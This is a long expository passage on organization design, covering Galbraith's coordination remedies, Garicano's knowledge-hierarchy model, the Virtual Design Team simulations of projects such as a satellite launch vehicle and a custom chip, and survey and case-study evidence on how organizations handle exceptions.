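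When two departments have to talk very often, their managers spend too much time on the phone, and it becomes more efficient to create a *liaison role* for someone who specializes in this communication. Galbraith and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at an insurance company. Its claims staff depended on computer specialists in another city and sent them written work orders, which led to constant conflict. A new head of IT stationed a few specialists with the claims staff, where they could watch people use the system and sometimes saw that the users needed training rather than new software.

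A liaison role connects two departments, but some problems involve seven or eight. Seven departments form 21 pairs, and an agreement between one pair may upset another pair's agreement. For these problems Galbraith recommended a *task force*, a temporary group with a member from each affected department, so the group can see how a proposed solution affects all of them. Some members may work on it full-time. When the problem is solved, the members go back to their usual jobs.

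If similar problems keep coming back, assembling a new task force each time makes little sense, so the organization makes the group permanent. Galbraith called this a *team*. Its main difficulty is leadership, because someone has to decide when the members cannot agree. On a new product, the technical manager might lead first, then the production manager, then the marketing manager, so that the person who breaks a deadlock at each stage is the one whose goals best fit the decision. But many decisions have no obvious leader.

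An *integrating role* is held by someone who belongs to none of the departments, such as a product or project manager. The departments' staff do not report to the integrator, who gets some influence from reporting to the general manager but more from knowing the work and not taking sides. Galbraith thought integrators had to persuade people and would lose their trust if they pulled rank. He also thought persuasion gets harder as tasks become more uncertain, presumably because it is less clear who is right.

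The organization can then give the integrator formal power, which turns the job into a *managerial linking role*. At first the integrator approves the departments' budgets. Later the integrator starts the budgeting process, and finally the integrator holds the money and buys the specialists' time from their departments. But the specialists still work for their department heads, who can put their own priorities first.

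If control of the money is not enough and self-contained units are impractical, the last step is the *matrix organization*, in which some people have two bosses. An engineer might report both to the head of engineering and to a project manager. The designer has to choose the level at which people have two bosses. Galbraith named no further step, so if the two bosses disagree and neither gives way, they still have to refer the exception to someone above them both.

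All seven forms take up people's time. Galbraith measured this by the share of managers who coordinate others' work, which was 22% in one plastics firm that Lawrence and Lorsch studied. Galbraith and colleagues also warn that people may find it hard to make decisions that hurt their own department unless the company rewards them for it. One department may bully the others. Worse, in their view, members may compromise to stay on good terms and leave the real problem unsolved.

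It can also become unclear who is responsible for what. According to Kamal, Galbraith proposed *responsibility charting* to address this in his 1977 book. People meet to list their joint decisions and agree on each person's part in them, such as who decides and who only needs to know. This requires another meeting, but it gives them some of the clarity of a single line of authority.

The matrix has an especially poor reputation. *The matrix organization*, an article on managing projects with a matrix, lists power struggles, anarchy and excessive overhead among the causes of its problems. In the 2002 article, Galbraith and colleagues also describe pairs of bosses who lack both the common ground and the skill to work out joint solutions. Galbraith (2008) defended the structure in *Designing Matrix Organizations that Actually Work*. According to his publisher's summary, he blames failures on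 managers who implement structures incorrectly, not on the structures themselves. This defense is hard to test, because any failed matrix can be called badly implemented. If a matrix needs unusually skilled managers, finding and training them is part of what it costs.

In the office, suppose pairs of workers settle half of the exceptions directly, taking 30 minutes each time. The manager's load falls to 5 hours a day, but the ten two-person conversations take 10 person-hours of the workers' time. This assumes the pairs have the authority to decide and do so as quickly and as well as the manager. It also assumes a referral takes up only the manager's time. If the worker must spend the 30 minutes in the manager's office, a referral also takes two people's time, and direct contact takes no more time in total.

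A full-time liaison works 8 hours a day, so the role takes less staff time than direct contact when pairs would otherwise settle more than 8 exceptions a day, provided the liaison can handle that many alone. If an exception affects seven people, a half-hour meeting takes 3.5 person-hours, while separate half-hour talks between every pair take 21. Giving every worker a second boss helps only if the two bosses divide the decisions between them. If both have to attend to all 20 exceptions, each needs 10 hours and both are overloaded.

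### Choosing by cost

Galbraith expected an organization to choose the remedy or combination of remedies that costs least in its circumstances.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Manager's hours | Mean time to a manager's decision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Two more days prevent half the exceptions | 5 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 400 customers wait up to two days longer |
| Self-contained units | Half the exceptions are disputes over a shared programmer | 5 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 8 person-hours |
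| Vertical information system | Better data halve the handling time | 5 | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes of typing, plus the system |
| Lateral relations | Pairs of workers settle half the exceptions | 5 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 10 person-hours |

The information system gives the fastest decisions for the same load because each exception, and every exception ahead of it in the queue, takes half as long. But how much of the workers' time it takes depends heavily on the assumed entry time. If each entry took two minutes instead of one, the workers would spend 13 hours 20 minutes a day typing, more time than lateral relations would take.

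Galbraith used his Boeing case study as an example of choosing a remedy by its cost. When Boeing introduced the 707 and 727, it had to convince airlines that jets could make money, and it could afford some slack in its schedules. Each department worked to a due date and made most of its own decisions until then. In 1964 demand rose sharply, and every delay meant fewer sales. The work on the 737 and 747 was still very uncertain, but Boeing could no longer afford the slack.

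In Galbraith's account, Boeing could have created self-contained units for the tail, the wing and the body, each with a smaller scheduling problem. On the 747 it instead kept its specialist departments and paid for a detailed central scheduling system similar to PERT, because it judged that specialization was worth more than the cost of the system. Boeing's tasks had been uncertain all along, and it changed its remedy because slack had become more expensive.

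The medical clinics faced a similar trade-off. The rural clinic could make its patients wait. The city clinic, whose doctors were each idle for fifteen minutes a day, switched to a continuously updated scheduling system that cost about $75,000 a year, or $300 a day over 250 working days. If the clinic had 50 to 72 doctors, the typical size Galbraith gave, they lost 12.5 to 18 hours a day in total. A system that recovered all of this time would have cost $17 to $24 per doctor-hour in 1968 dollars, without counting the time it saved patients.

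Galbraith's statistical evidence for these trade-offs is weak. He reported early results from the 32 research and development projects, treating PERT as a sign of a detailed information system and a contract without competitive bidding as a sign of slack. Projects with either one overran less, as he expected, but the t-statistics were only about 1.5 for PERT and 1.0 for the type of contract, and researchers usually look for about 2. The strongest result, which he did not expect and had no obvious explanation for, was that projects with their own staff, many subcontractors and no PERT did best. With eight explanatory variables and only 32 projects, that result may well have been chance.

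The costs are also hard to compare because different people bear them. The office manager might prefer longer deadlines to a new computer system because the customers' waiting does not appear in the office's budget. The cheapest remedy for the organization may then be the most expensive overall. Kamal makes a related complaint that Galbraith, when discussing lateral relations in his 1977 book, seems more concerned with short-term efficiency than with whether the organization will survive.

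An organization that doesn't choose a remedy gets slack by default. As Galbraith put it, "not to decide is to decide." In the version of the office where workers have to wait for the manager's decisions, at least eight of them are waiting on average, which adds up to at least 64 person-hours a day. A deliberate remedy takes 8 or 10 person-hours a day and leaves roughly 13 hours of waiting. Unplanned slack is also harder to cope with. A customer who expects an answer in three days and gets it in five can't plan around the delay, as they could if the office had promised an answer in five days.

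### Exceptions that more data cannot settle

In comparing costs, Galbraith treats the remedies as different ways of doing the same job. Daft and Lengel disagreed, arguing that more data can even add to the confusion when a situation is equivocal, or open to conflicting interpretations. For instance, if managers from engineering, marketing and production disagree about which goals the company should emphasize, they cannot find out who is right from an outside report.

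Daft and Lengel ranked seven ways of processing information by how well they resolve equivocality. From best to worst, they are group meetings, integrators, direct contact, planning, special reports, formal information systems and finally rules, which are only good for questions that someone has already answered. The ranking depends on what they call richness, the ability of a communication to change people's understanding within a given time. Talking face to face is the richest medium because people can see at once whether they have understood each other, and numerical reports are the least rich. Planning is in the middle because managers first have to argue about their goals and can then compare results with the figures in the plan.

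A task force and an information system may both process a lot of information and still be poor substitutes for each other. A monthly report on scrap rates will not get two departments to agree on what counts as scrap, and a meeting is a slow way to distribute a thousand figures. The choice also depends on how differently the departments see their work. Two engineering departments that depend heavily on each other can coordinate mostly through schedules and databases, because both departments already interpret these the same way. Departments that depend on each other but see their work very differently need integrators, task forces or a matrix. Daft and Lengel called their ranking tentative and acknowledged that nobody had tested it directly.

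The objection makes a large difference in the office. Suppose 5 of the 20 exceptions are equivocal and take an hour each, while the other 15 take 20 minutes each. The total is still 10 hours. If an information system halves the handling time of only the clear exceptions, the manager's load falls to 7.5 hours instead of 5. That is 94% of the manager's day, close to the point where delays become serious. An office that didn't check how many of its exceptions were equivocal would greatly overestimate how much the system would help.

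Galbraith partly anticipated this. He wrote that vertical information systems work well if the data are formal and quantifiable, but that if the data are qualitative and ambiguous, it may be easier to move the decision down to where the information is. Mintzberg likewise argued that organizations give power to the people who have the knowledge. All of them would use fewer reports and more conversation when the information is qualitative and ambiguous.

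But they had different problems in mind. Galbraith's remark is about information that exists at a lower level and is hard to send up. The salesperson in Baghdad knows his clients, so he should decide how to deal with them. In the cases that worried Daft and Lengel, nobody at any level may know the answer. If engineering and marketing disagree about what the company should aim for, moving the decision down to either department lets that department win. Daft and Lengel would bring both sides together, and they noted that direct contact can take place between levels as well as between departments. Their argument therefore supports talking in person, but it does not settle whether the other person should be a colleague or a superior.

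Whether workers can resolve a problem themselves depends partly on their authority. An office might tell its workers to pay refunds the same day and also to check every refund with the customer's bank, which takes two days. More data won't show them which instruction matters more. Two workers can agree to pay first and check later, but if they have no authority to change the rules, the office may hold them responsible for every refund that turns out to be fraudulent. Their manager can resolve the conflict by dropping one of the rules.

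## Models and simulations of passing problems upward

The office example took as given how many cases workers refer and how long the manager needs for each, but an organization can change both by choosing how much each person learns. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, worked out who should learn what when learning and communication both take resources. In his model, a hierarchy uses few resources to get problems to people who can solve them.

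### Garicano's model

Each worker meets one problem per period and produces something only if somebody solves it. Learning to solve a type of problem takes resources, and the knowledge is useful only when that type comes up. A worker who learned everything would therefore spend a lot of resources on knowledge he rarely used. He can pass a problem to someone else instead, but that person has to spend time on it even if she doesn't know the answer.

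The most efficient arrangement in the model is a pyramid. The workers at the bottom do all the production and learn to solve the most common problems. Everyone above them only solves problems, and each higher layer learns to solve rarer ones. Problems go up one layer at a time because a worker who is stuck usually can't tell who knows the answer. If he could, he would go straight to the right specialist.

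*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which builds on the model, adds that such hierarchies are best when the work needs tacit knowledge, which people cannot write down. If an expert could write her answer down as a rule, the workers could follow it without asking her again.

To see how many workers one problem-solver can serve, let *n* be the number of workers, *p* the share of problems they pass up, and *h* the time she spends on each, as a fraction of a period. The workers pass up *np* problems per period, which take *nph* of her time. She has exactly one period to spend, so *nph* = 1 and

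*n = 1 / (h × p).*

Suppose a period is an 8-hour day and *h* is 0.2. She spends 1 hour 36 minutes on each problem, so she can deal with 5 a day. She can serve 50 workers if they pass 10% of their problems up to her, but only 25 if they pass up 20%.

The formula assumes that the problem-solver is busy every minute, but according to the queue calculation, delays grow without limit at that load. If she is busy only 75% of the time, to keep waits reasonable, she can serve 37 workers instead of 50.

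The same reasoning gives the size of each layer. With *h* at 0.2, 1,000 workers who pass up 10% of their problems, or 100 a day, need 20 problem-solvers. If the problem-solvers handle 90% of these, the other 10 go further up and keep 2 people busy at the top. The pyramid narrows because each layer solves some of the problems.

The gain from the hierarchy depends on *h* being well below 1. *The Turing Valley* (2024) explains that a problem-solver saves time by telling the worker what to do and leaving him to carry it out. If a referred problem took her as long as one she handled entirely herself, she would handle no more problems than if she worked alone. Assuming she can solve everything the workers can, the referred problems would also be harder than average, because the workers would already have solved the easy ones. She would do better to work on fresh problems herself.

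### Cheaper communication and cheaper knowledge

Cheaper communication and cheaper knowledge have opposite effects on how much workers refer. To see why, suppose each unit of knowledge lets a person solve 63% of the problems that were still beyond them, and costs *c* per period, where a solved problem is worth 1. A worker with *z* units then passes up a share exp(−*z*). An expert who learns *s* further units, without learning what the workers already know, leaves a share exp(−*z* − *s*) unsolved. Output per person after the cost of learning is

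*[n(1 − exp(−z − s) − cz) − cs] / (n + 1), where n = exp(z) / h.*

The table gives the values that maximize this for illustrative costs, which are not Garicano's. Its last column adds a second layer of experts, who take the problems the first layer cannot solve.

| | *h* | *c* | Share passed up | Workers per expert | Extra output from a second expert layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22% | 23 | 0.4% |
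| Cheaper communication | 0.1 | 0.05 | 41% | 24 | 0.5% |
| Cheaper knowledge | 0.2 | 0.025 | 12% | 43 | 0.1% |

When communication takes less time, asking becomes more attractive than learning, so workers learn less and refer almost twice as many problems to the expert. She spends half as long on each problem, but because each worker sends her so many more, she can serve hardly any more workers. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers learn more and refer about half as many problems, so the expert can serve nearly twice as many workers.

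A second layer of experts saves the first from learning to solve the rarest problems, but those problems then take up two people's time. Easier communication reduces the time spent on the second handling, while easier learning reduces the effort that the second layer saves. If setting up a layer has some fixed cost, organizations should therefore have more layers when communication is easy and fewer when knowledge is easy to acquire.

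In this example, workers who refer 41% of their problems produce more per person than workers who refer 22%, because they can ask for help more easily. A high referral rate is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble. *Knowledge-based hierarchies*, a 2015 survey by Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, reported that the few empirical studies done by then had confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

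In Garicano's model, problems go up because the person above knows more, and solving one problem has no effect on any other. Galbraith's exceptions go up because the person above can see more of the units that the decision affects. The foreman of a machine shop may know better than anyone how to repair a broken lathe, but he can't decide whether assembly or the customer should wait. An organization that planned its managers' time only by what its workers don't know would allow no time for such decisions.

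### The Virtual Design Team

In an engineering project, one failed part can force changes in several others. In the late 1980s, Raymond Levitt's group at Stanford began building the Virtual Design Team, a computer simulation of such projects. According to *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations*, the program "extends and operationalizes" Galbraith's theory. In *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, Levitt and Kunz (2002) explained that Galbraith's advice was too general to guide a manager on a specific project. They therefore programmed the actions of individual workers and managers, and the simulated delays resulted from those actions.

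The user describes the project's activities, who is responsible for each, who reports to whom and how people communicate. *The "Virtual Design Team"* (Jin, Levitt and colleagues, 1994) describes how the program generates exceptions. When a simulated engineer finishes a piece of work, the program randomly determines whether it has failed. The probability of failure depends on the activity's complexity and how well the engineer's skills fit it. If the work has failed, the engineer sends an exception to whoever has the authority to deal with it and waits for a decision.

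A setting called centralization determines how far up the exception is likely to go. In a centralized project it usually goes to the overall design manager, and in a decentralized one to the manager of the subteam. The manager decides whether the engineer should rework the failed piece, correct it or ignore the failure. Rework on one activity may create work in others that depend on it.

Managers have other work too, so exceptions wait in an in-tray along with messages and routine tasks. In the program, managers choose the next item by priority alone 50% of the time, by time waited, weighted by priority, 20% of the time, by taking whatever is on top 20% of the time, and at random 10% of the time. An urgent exception can therefore wait while the manager reads something trivial. Jin and colleagues based these rules on what they called limited field observations, so the exact percentages are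 not very reliable.

If the manager's decision doesn't arrive within a set time, the engineer ignores the failure and goes on to the next task. Jin and colleagues call this "delegation by default". In the queue calculation, an overloaded manager's backlog keeps growing. In this model, the engineers eventually stop waiting, which reduces the delay but lowers quality.

Levitt and Kunz argued that this also happens in real projects. Workers who get no answer use their own judgment, while senior managers still believe someone is answering the questions. Parts that nobody coordinated then fail to fit together, which creates new questions for the same overloaded managers.

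Researchers can use the simulation to compare the risks of sending exceptions higher or lower. Jin and colleagues expected higher managers to see more of the project and order more rework, but to keep engineers waiting longer. On a Norwegian subsea oil project, moving from low to high centralization increased the simulated duration by 4%, while the project manager had predicted 17%. Jin and colleagues considered this close enough because both figures were increases of the same order of magnitude. But the manager's figure was about four times the simulated one, and neither measures the actual effect of more centralization on the project.

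### A launch vehicle and a chip

In the mid-1990s, Levitt and Kunz's group ran a better test on a defense contractor's project to turn a Navy missile launcher into a commercial satellite launch vehicle. The Navy had allowed five to seven years for each new version, but commercial customers wanted delivery in one year. Three months in, the group simulated two of the project's five development teams.

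The simulation predicted no problems for the structures team but showed three avionics engineers falling badly behind. They were responsible for working with an outside supplier of cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring that connect the vehicle's electronics. The company had outsourced the harnesses to save money, but the compressed schedule would require about ten times as much coordination as its in-house team had needed. Levitt and Kunz predicted a backlog that would at times exceed 50 working days, a launch delay of about four months and a serious risk to the quality of the harness. They suggested using five engineers instead of three and choosing more skilled ones.

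The project's leaders made no changes. The vehicle launched four months late, within a few days of the predicted date, and soon went out of control, so the safety officer had to destroy it. According to the company's analysis, heat from a nearby source most likely melted the insulation on a cable harness and caused a short circuit.

The prediction is impressive because the group made it about a year in advance and the company did not act on it. But this is a single case, reported by the people who built the program, and it doesn't show how often such predictions are wrong. It is also stronger evidence that overload causes delay than that overload caused the crash. The simulation does not represent the content of the engineering work, so it could identify a team likely to miss messages but not a cable in the wrong place.

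In a later project, managers did use the predictions. A company that Levitt and Kunz call "Somersault" needed a custom chip for a handheld organizer by late May 1998. Its engineers thought they could finish in time, but the simulation predicted mid-September. It also predicted that the worst bottleneck would be the chip architect, who would fall up to eighteen working days behind because he had to answer his subordinates' questions and attend meetings as well as do his own design work.

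The managers then tested remedies in the simulation. Letting lower-level staff decide more exceptions saved only a few days and made important communications too likely to fail. Adding staff brought the predicted date forward to early August, reassigning tasks saved another week, and hiring more skilled engineers to check the design saved three more.

That still left them in mid-July. They reached May by accepting a slower chip, which was good enough for the product and much easier to lay out. In Galbraith's terms this was slack, since they lowered a performance standard. Levitt and Kunz's summary of Galbraith's remedies lists decentralized decisions instead of slack, but here slack saved far more time than decentralizing would have.

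The team finished in the second week of May, about a week before the revised prediction. That is encouraging, though nobody knows how long the original plan would have taken.

Levitt and Kunz restricted their method to projects of a kind that the organization has done before, carried out by people whose goals largely agree. They excluded novel research, serious conflicts over goals, and service work where an early diagnosis determines the next steps. These limits are reasonable for a program that needs a list of activities before it can start, but they exclude some of the most uncertain work that Galbraith wrote about, including diagnosing new patients at medical clinics.

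### Headquarters and team size

A user of the Virtual Design Team has to propose each structure and test it. In *Organization Design for Complex Worlds*, Libgober (2026) instead calculated the best structure for a much simpler organization. He studied what he calls horizontal complexity, which is high when similar tasks require very different actions. For example, a chain of shops faces little of it if neighboring shops need nearly the same stock, and a lot if their customers want very different things. Horizontal complexity is different from difficulty, which determines who handles a problem in Garicano's model.

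Each worker in Libgober's model sees local conditions and adapts to them. Headquarters tries to predict the average action of each team and suffers a loss when it is wrong. It has limited attention, so it can't learn everything about every team. Larger teams leave headquarters with fewer teams to follow, but they make it harder for workers to adapt, because each worker has to coordinate with more teammates.

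Suppose each additional teammate raises the cost of adapting by a fraction *β* of what it would be for a worker alone. Let *r* be the share of the variation between tasks that headquarters still doesn't know about after using its attention as well as it can. Libgober's conditions then give a best team size of

*k = √(r / 2β),*

or 1 if the formula gives less than 1. If *β* is 0.02 and headquarters knows nothing, *r* is 1 and the best team has 5 members. If headquarters can resolve 64% of the variation, *r* is 0.36 and the best team has 3. Once it can resolve 96%, each worker should work alone. More attention at headquarters therefore leads to smaller teams, because it needs less help from teams in keeping track of the work.

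The effect of complexity on the best team size depends on which kind of variation grows. Headquarters does best by attending to the largest patterns, such as a swing in demand that affects most shops at once. If those patterns grow, adapting becomes harder for workers, but headquarters absorbs much of the added uncertainty, so smaller teams are better. If the variation that headquarters ignores grows, such as differences between individual shops, larger teams are better. Libgober applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. A tool that lets headquarters attend to more makes teams smaller, while one that simplifies the environment can make them larger, because it mostly removes the large patterns that headquarters was already watching.

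If all the variation in the model doubles, both kinds of loss double and the best team size stays the same, because the attention budget resolves the same share of the variation however large it is. Headquarters is therefore never overloaded. This conflicts with Galbraith's view, in which managers' work grows with the number of exceptions.

The case for teams also assumes that headquarters suffers its loss once per team. If it suffered the loss once per worker, everyone should work alone. Libgober's reason for the assumption is that headquarters gives each team one target or instruction. This seems plausible for a company that manages through team leaders, but less so where a mistake by any one worker can hurt the whole organization.

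In this basic model, workers never pass a particular problem up. Headquarters chooses beforehand what to watch, and the workers handle everything local themselves. The model therefore supports having someone higher up follow what many units have in common, but it doesn't show who should handle an unexpected case that stops one unit.

### Workers who do not know they are wrong

A model can show what follows from its assumptions, and the results are sometimes surprising. For example, easier communication can make it sensible for workers to know less. But a model can't show that real workers satisfy its assumptions, and one of the most doubtful is that workers know when they need help.

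Garicano's model, the Virtual Design Team and Libgober's model all leave out the worker who thinks a case is finished when it isn't, like the clerk who gave the wrong discount. In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem always knows it. In the Virtual Design Team, the simulated engineers check every piece of work, and every failure the program generates becomes an exception. They may later ignore a failure, but they always notice it first. Libgober's workers see their local conditions perfectly.

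Such workers can make an organization look more efficient than it is. Suppose workers can't solve 20% of their problems but notice only half of these, so they pass only 10% upward. With *h* at 0.2, the formula allows 50 workers per problem-solver instead of 25. But 10% of all problems get a wrong answer, and neither the worker nor the problem-solver knows which ones. A manager who judged workers by how rarely they asked for help would prefer these workers to ones who noticed every mistake.

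Workers can also refer too many problems. If they notice everything they can't solve but also refer another 10% that they could have solved, one problem-solver can serve only about 17 of them. Training them to refer less would help in this case but do harm in the previous one. The number of referrals alone does not show which kind of worker an organization has.

Checking finished work can catch mistakes that workers miss, but it takes much more of the problem-solver's time. Suppose she checks every problem that the workers in the first case believe they have solved, and each check takes 0.05 of a day, or 24 minutes. If she finds every mistake and spends the usual 0.2 of a day solving each problem the workers couldn't, she can serve about 12 workers instead of 50. Slightly more than half of her time goes into checking, and most of the answers she checks are right. Whether this is worthwhile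 depends on how much damage an unnoticed mistake does and whether she would recognize it.

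## Surveys and case studies of working organizations

Most researchers have compared organizations, or units within one organization, whose tasks differ in uncertainty, because they can rarely make a company's task more uncertain themselves. Galbraith's theory predicts that organizations or units with more uncertain tasks will rely less on rules and referring exceptions upward, and more on lateral relations. Tushman and Nadler add that organizations perform better when their information-processing capacity fits their task. Field studies support the first prediction more consistently than the second.

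### New products and integrators

In his 1974 article, Galbraith drew on Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's study of ten companies in the plastics, food and container industries. He compared one successful company from each industry.

| | Plastics | Food | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products in the last ten years | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Lateral relations | Direct contact, teams at three levels, an integrating department | Direct contact, task forces, integrators | Direct contact |
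| Integrators as a share of managers | 22% | 17% | 0% |

All three companies also used rules, hierarchy and planning. If the share of new products is a fair measure of uncertainty, the companies with more uncertain tasks kept the simple ways of coordinating and added more elaborate ones. Galbraith's sequence of seven lateral relations predicts this pattern.

But with only three companies, the shares would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if integrators had nothing to do with new products. The industries also differ in their technology and customers, which might explain the pattern equally well. Because Galbraith included only successful companies, his table cannot show that a plastics company without integrators would have done worse.

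Galbraith's 1970 case study of Boeing avoids some of these problems by following one organization through a change. After demand rose in 1964, Boeing moved from using slack to central scheduling. The work was highly uncertain both before and after, so the case is better evidence that the remedies can replace one another than that uncertainty creates the need for them.

The Boeing case also has weaknesses. Galbraith arrived in 1967, three years after demand rose, so he had to rely partly on records and people's memories. Boeing was also building more aircraft, which would have given its departments more to coordinate even if nothing else had changed. Galbraith had no comparable company that kept the old methods, so he could not tell how much the new ones helped.

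### Rules, supervisors and meetings

*Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig, 1976) compared 197 work units of a large employment security agency, which helps people find jobs and pays unemployment benefits. Comparing units within one organization removes differences in industry and company policy. Units with more uncertain tasks relied less on rules, plans and supervisors, and more on direct contact between colleagues and on group meetings. Interdependence had a different effect, with departments communicating more as their members became more interdependent, according to Daft and Lengel's summary of the study.

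This is some of the most direct evidence that exceptions leave the hierarchy as they become more common. But it does not show that the units were right to handle them this way, because it compared the units' tasks and structures, not their results. The same people also described both their tasks and how they coordinated, so those who spent a lot of time in meetings may well have judged their work to be more uncertain because of the meetings.

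If a supervisor calls a meeting, listens to the discussion and then decides, the unit is still referring the matter upward, but in front of the group instead of privately. A survey that counts meetings cannot show whether a supervisor decided or colleagues settled the matter among themselves.

Linda Argote also examined performance in *Input Uncertainty and Organizational Coordination in Hospital Emergency Units* (1982), which compared emergency units in 30 hospitals. She distinguished programmed coordination, which people arrange beforehand through rules and plans, from non-programmed coordination, which they work out on the spot. Programmed coordination contributed more to a unit's effectiveness when uncertainty was low, and non-programmed coordination contributed more when it was high. Researchers using Van de Ven and Drazin's interaction approach look for this kind of result.

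Thirty units is a small sample for detecting such an effect, and emergency units are unusual because they have so few alternatives. They can't postpone treating a heart attack, whereas a job shop can quote a longer delivery time when its work becomes less predictable. Improvised coordination might matter less in organizations that can use slack in this way.

Both studies treat rules and conversation largely as substitutes, but Gittell (2002), in *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups*, found that routines improved the interaction between staff instead of replacing it in the patient care she studied. She measured relational coordination, which depends on frequent communication and good working relationships. Team meetings and boundary spanners (people whose job is to connect different groups) improved performance by strengthening relational coordination, as organization design theory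 would predict, but so did routines.

Routines can help staff notice exceptions. Suppose that under a hospital's routine for knee surgery, the patient should walk on the second day. A nurse who sees that the patient can't walk then knows that something is wrong and that the physical therapist needs to be told. Without the routine, the nurse might not have recognized the exception. An organization that dropped its rules because its work had become uncertain could therefore lose one of its best ways of noticing exceptions.

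Faraj and Xiao (2006) studied a trauma center in depth in *Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations*. Staff there face high uncertainty, have little time to decide and can make catastrophic mistakes, so referring a problem up the hierarchy would be useless if the answer took hours. Faraj and Xiao emphasized two kinds of practice. Expertise coordination gets the right specialist's knowledge to the patient in time, and dialogic coordination is how staff respond to one another when something unexpected happens. Because the study covers only one center, it can't show that centers with these practices save more patients than those without them.

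### Who talks to whom in research laboratories

Galbraith's theory is about information, so a natural test is to record who talks to whom. Michael Tushman did this in several studies of research laboratories. Daft and Lengel list two of them among the studies finding that units with more varied tasks process more information. In a third, *Communication Patterns, Project Performance, and Task Characteristics* (1979), Katz and Tushman also examined which conversations were associated with better results.

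One study took place in the research and development laboratory of a large American corporation, which employed 350 engineers and scientists on 61 projects. On randomly chosen days over 15 weeks, each person listed everyone they had spoken to about work and marked whether the conversation was about technical problems or administrative matters. The response rate was 93%. Project members classified their own work as research, development or technical service, which means improving existing products and processes. Nine senior managers rated the technical performance of the projects they knew.

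Total communication had no clear relation to performance across all the projects. Differences appeared only when Katz and Tushman separated the 55 projects they could classify by type of work and looked at who talked to whom.

| | Research | Development | Technical service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Talk within the project | More talk went with higher ratings | No clear relation | More administrative talk went with lower ratings |
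| Outside contacts that went with higher ratings | Professionals elsewhere and consultants | Marketing, manufacturing and other parts of the company | Professionals elsewhere |
| Who had these contacts in the better projects | Most members | Most members | A few members |

Katz and Tushman's explanation is based on who has the expertise. In routine work, exceptions are few and people higher up often know best how to settle them. In research, no single person knows enough, so members have to combine what they know, and a supervisor who insisted on hearing every technical problem would mostly add delay.

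When project members discussed administrative matters such as schedules and budgets with people outside the project, however, more contact usually went with lower ratings, whatever the type of work. Katz and Tushman concluded that project leaders handled these contacts best. So even in research, where colleagues settle technical problems, it may help to have one person negotiate with the rest of the organization.

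The administrative results have another plausible explanation. Being late or over budget will lead a project's members to talk more about schedules and budgets. Katz and Tushman acknowledged that their study was correlational and that performance could affect communication as well as the reverse.

They also compared seven areas of communication, two kinds of content and three types of project, which gives up to 42 correlations with performance. If none of the relationships were real, about two would still pass the usual 5% significance test. One significant result, the benefit of outside professionals to technical service projects, was the opposite of what they had predicted. The broad difference between research and routine work deserves more confidence than any single correlation.

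Keller (1994), in *Technology Information-Processing Fit and the Performance of R-and-D Project Groups*, had a larger sample of 98 groups and followed them over time. He measured how nonroutine each group's work was and how much information the group processed, and calculated the misfit between them as an absolute difference:

*misfit = |nonroutineness − information processing|.*

Management gave groups with less misfit better ratings for project quality, both at the time and a year later. The later ratings support Tushman and Nadler's prediction better than a single set of measurements would, because they cannot have caused the earlier fit. Something else, such as a capable leader, could still have produced both the fit and the ratings.

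The formula treats too much information processing and too little as equally bad. On a five-point scale, a group with very nonroutine work (5) and moderate information processing (3) has a misfit of 2. So does a group with fairly routine work (2) and a lot of information processing (4). The first group might be making mistakes because its members don't talk enough, and the second might be wasting time in meetings. Galbraith's overload argument is only about the first kind of misfit, but a correlation between this measure and performance could come mostly from either kind.

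Keller also tested a second kind of fit, based on how unanalyzable the work was (how hard it was to find a known procedure for solving a problem), but this fit did not predict performance. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) made a similar distinction in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure* between a task's variability and its difficulty. A claims office may get many different kinds of claim and have a good manual for each, while a laboratory may work on one problem for years without knowing how to solve it.

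Keller's result counts against the idea that hard problems simply need more communication. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, more conversations may not help. Or the content of the conversations may matter more than their number, as Daft and Lengel's ranking of media by richness suggests.

Cheng and Miller (1985), in *Coordination and Output Attainment in Work Units Performing Non-routine Tasks*, tested whether the source of information also matters, using academic research units in Austria, Belgium, Hungary and Poland. In all four national samples, the effect of coordination on output depended on where a unit got its information. This fits Katz and Tushman's finding that useful contacts differed between types of project, and is some evidence that such patterns are not limited to one American laboratory.

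### Technology that moves decisions down or up

Galbraith treated reports, plans and computers as one remedy, the vertical information system. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, argued that such systems combine two technologies with opposite effects. Information technology makes it easier to look things up, which moves decisions down the hierarchy, while communication technology makes it easier to ask someone else, which moves decisions up. Both predictions come from Garicano's model.

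Bloom and colleagues give the example of nurses, who with better access to medical information can diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor. They also give the example of ambassadors, who a century ago could make decisions about war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Today's ambassadors can ask easily and make few major decisions.

To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined a survey of manufacturing plants in the United States and seven European countries with commercial data on the software the companies used. The survey measured how free plant managers were to invest, hire people, introduce products and set sales policy without headquarters, and how free production workers were to choose their tasks and set their pace without the plant manager.

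The main information technology for plant managers was enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks, machine failures, staff and finance. For production workers, it was computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both were associated with more autonomy for their users and more people reporting to the plant manager. Intranets, which Bloom and colleagues used to measure communication technology, were associated with less autonomy for both plant managers and production workers. As the theory predicts, intranets had no clear effect on the number of people reporting to a manager.

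These correlations could arise because companies that trust their plant managers also buy them better software. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for causes of software use that should have no other effect on autonomy. One was distance from Walldorf, Germany, the home of SAP, the first major seller of ERP. Plants closer to Walldorf were more likely to use ERP. The other was the price of telecommunications, which varies between countries because of regulation and should matter most in industries that rely heavily on intranets. Using only the variation in technology that came from these two causes, they found stronger effects in the same directions.

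The method fails if distance from Walldorf affects autonomy in some other way. For example, regions near SAP might have better-educated workers, whom companies would trust with more decisions anyway. Bloom and colleagues controlled for education, but no study can control for every difference between regions.

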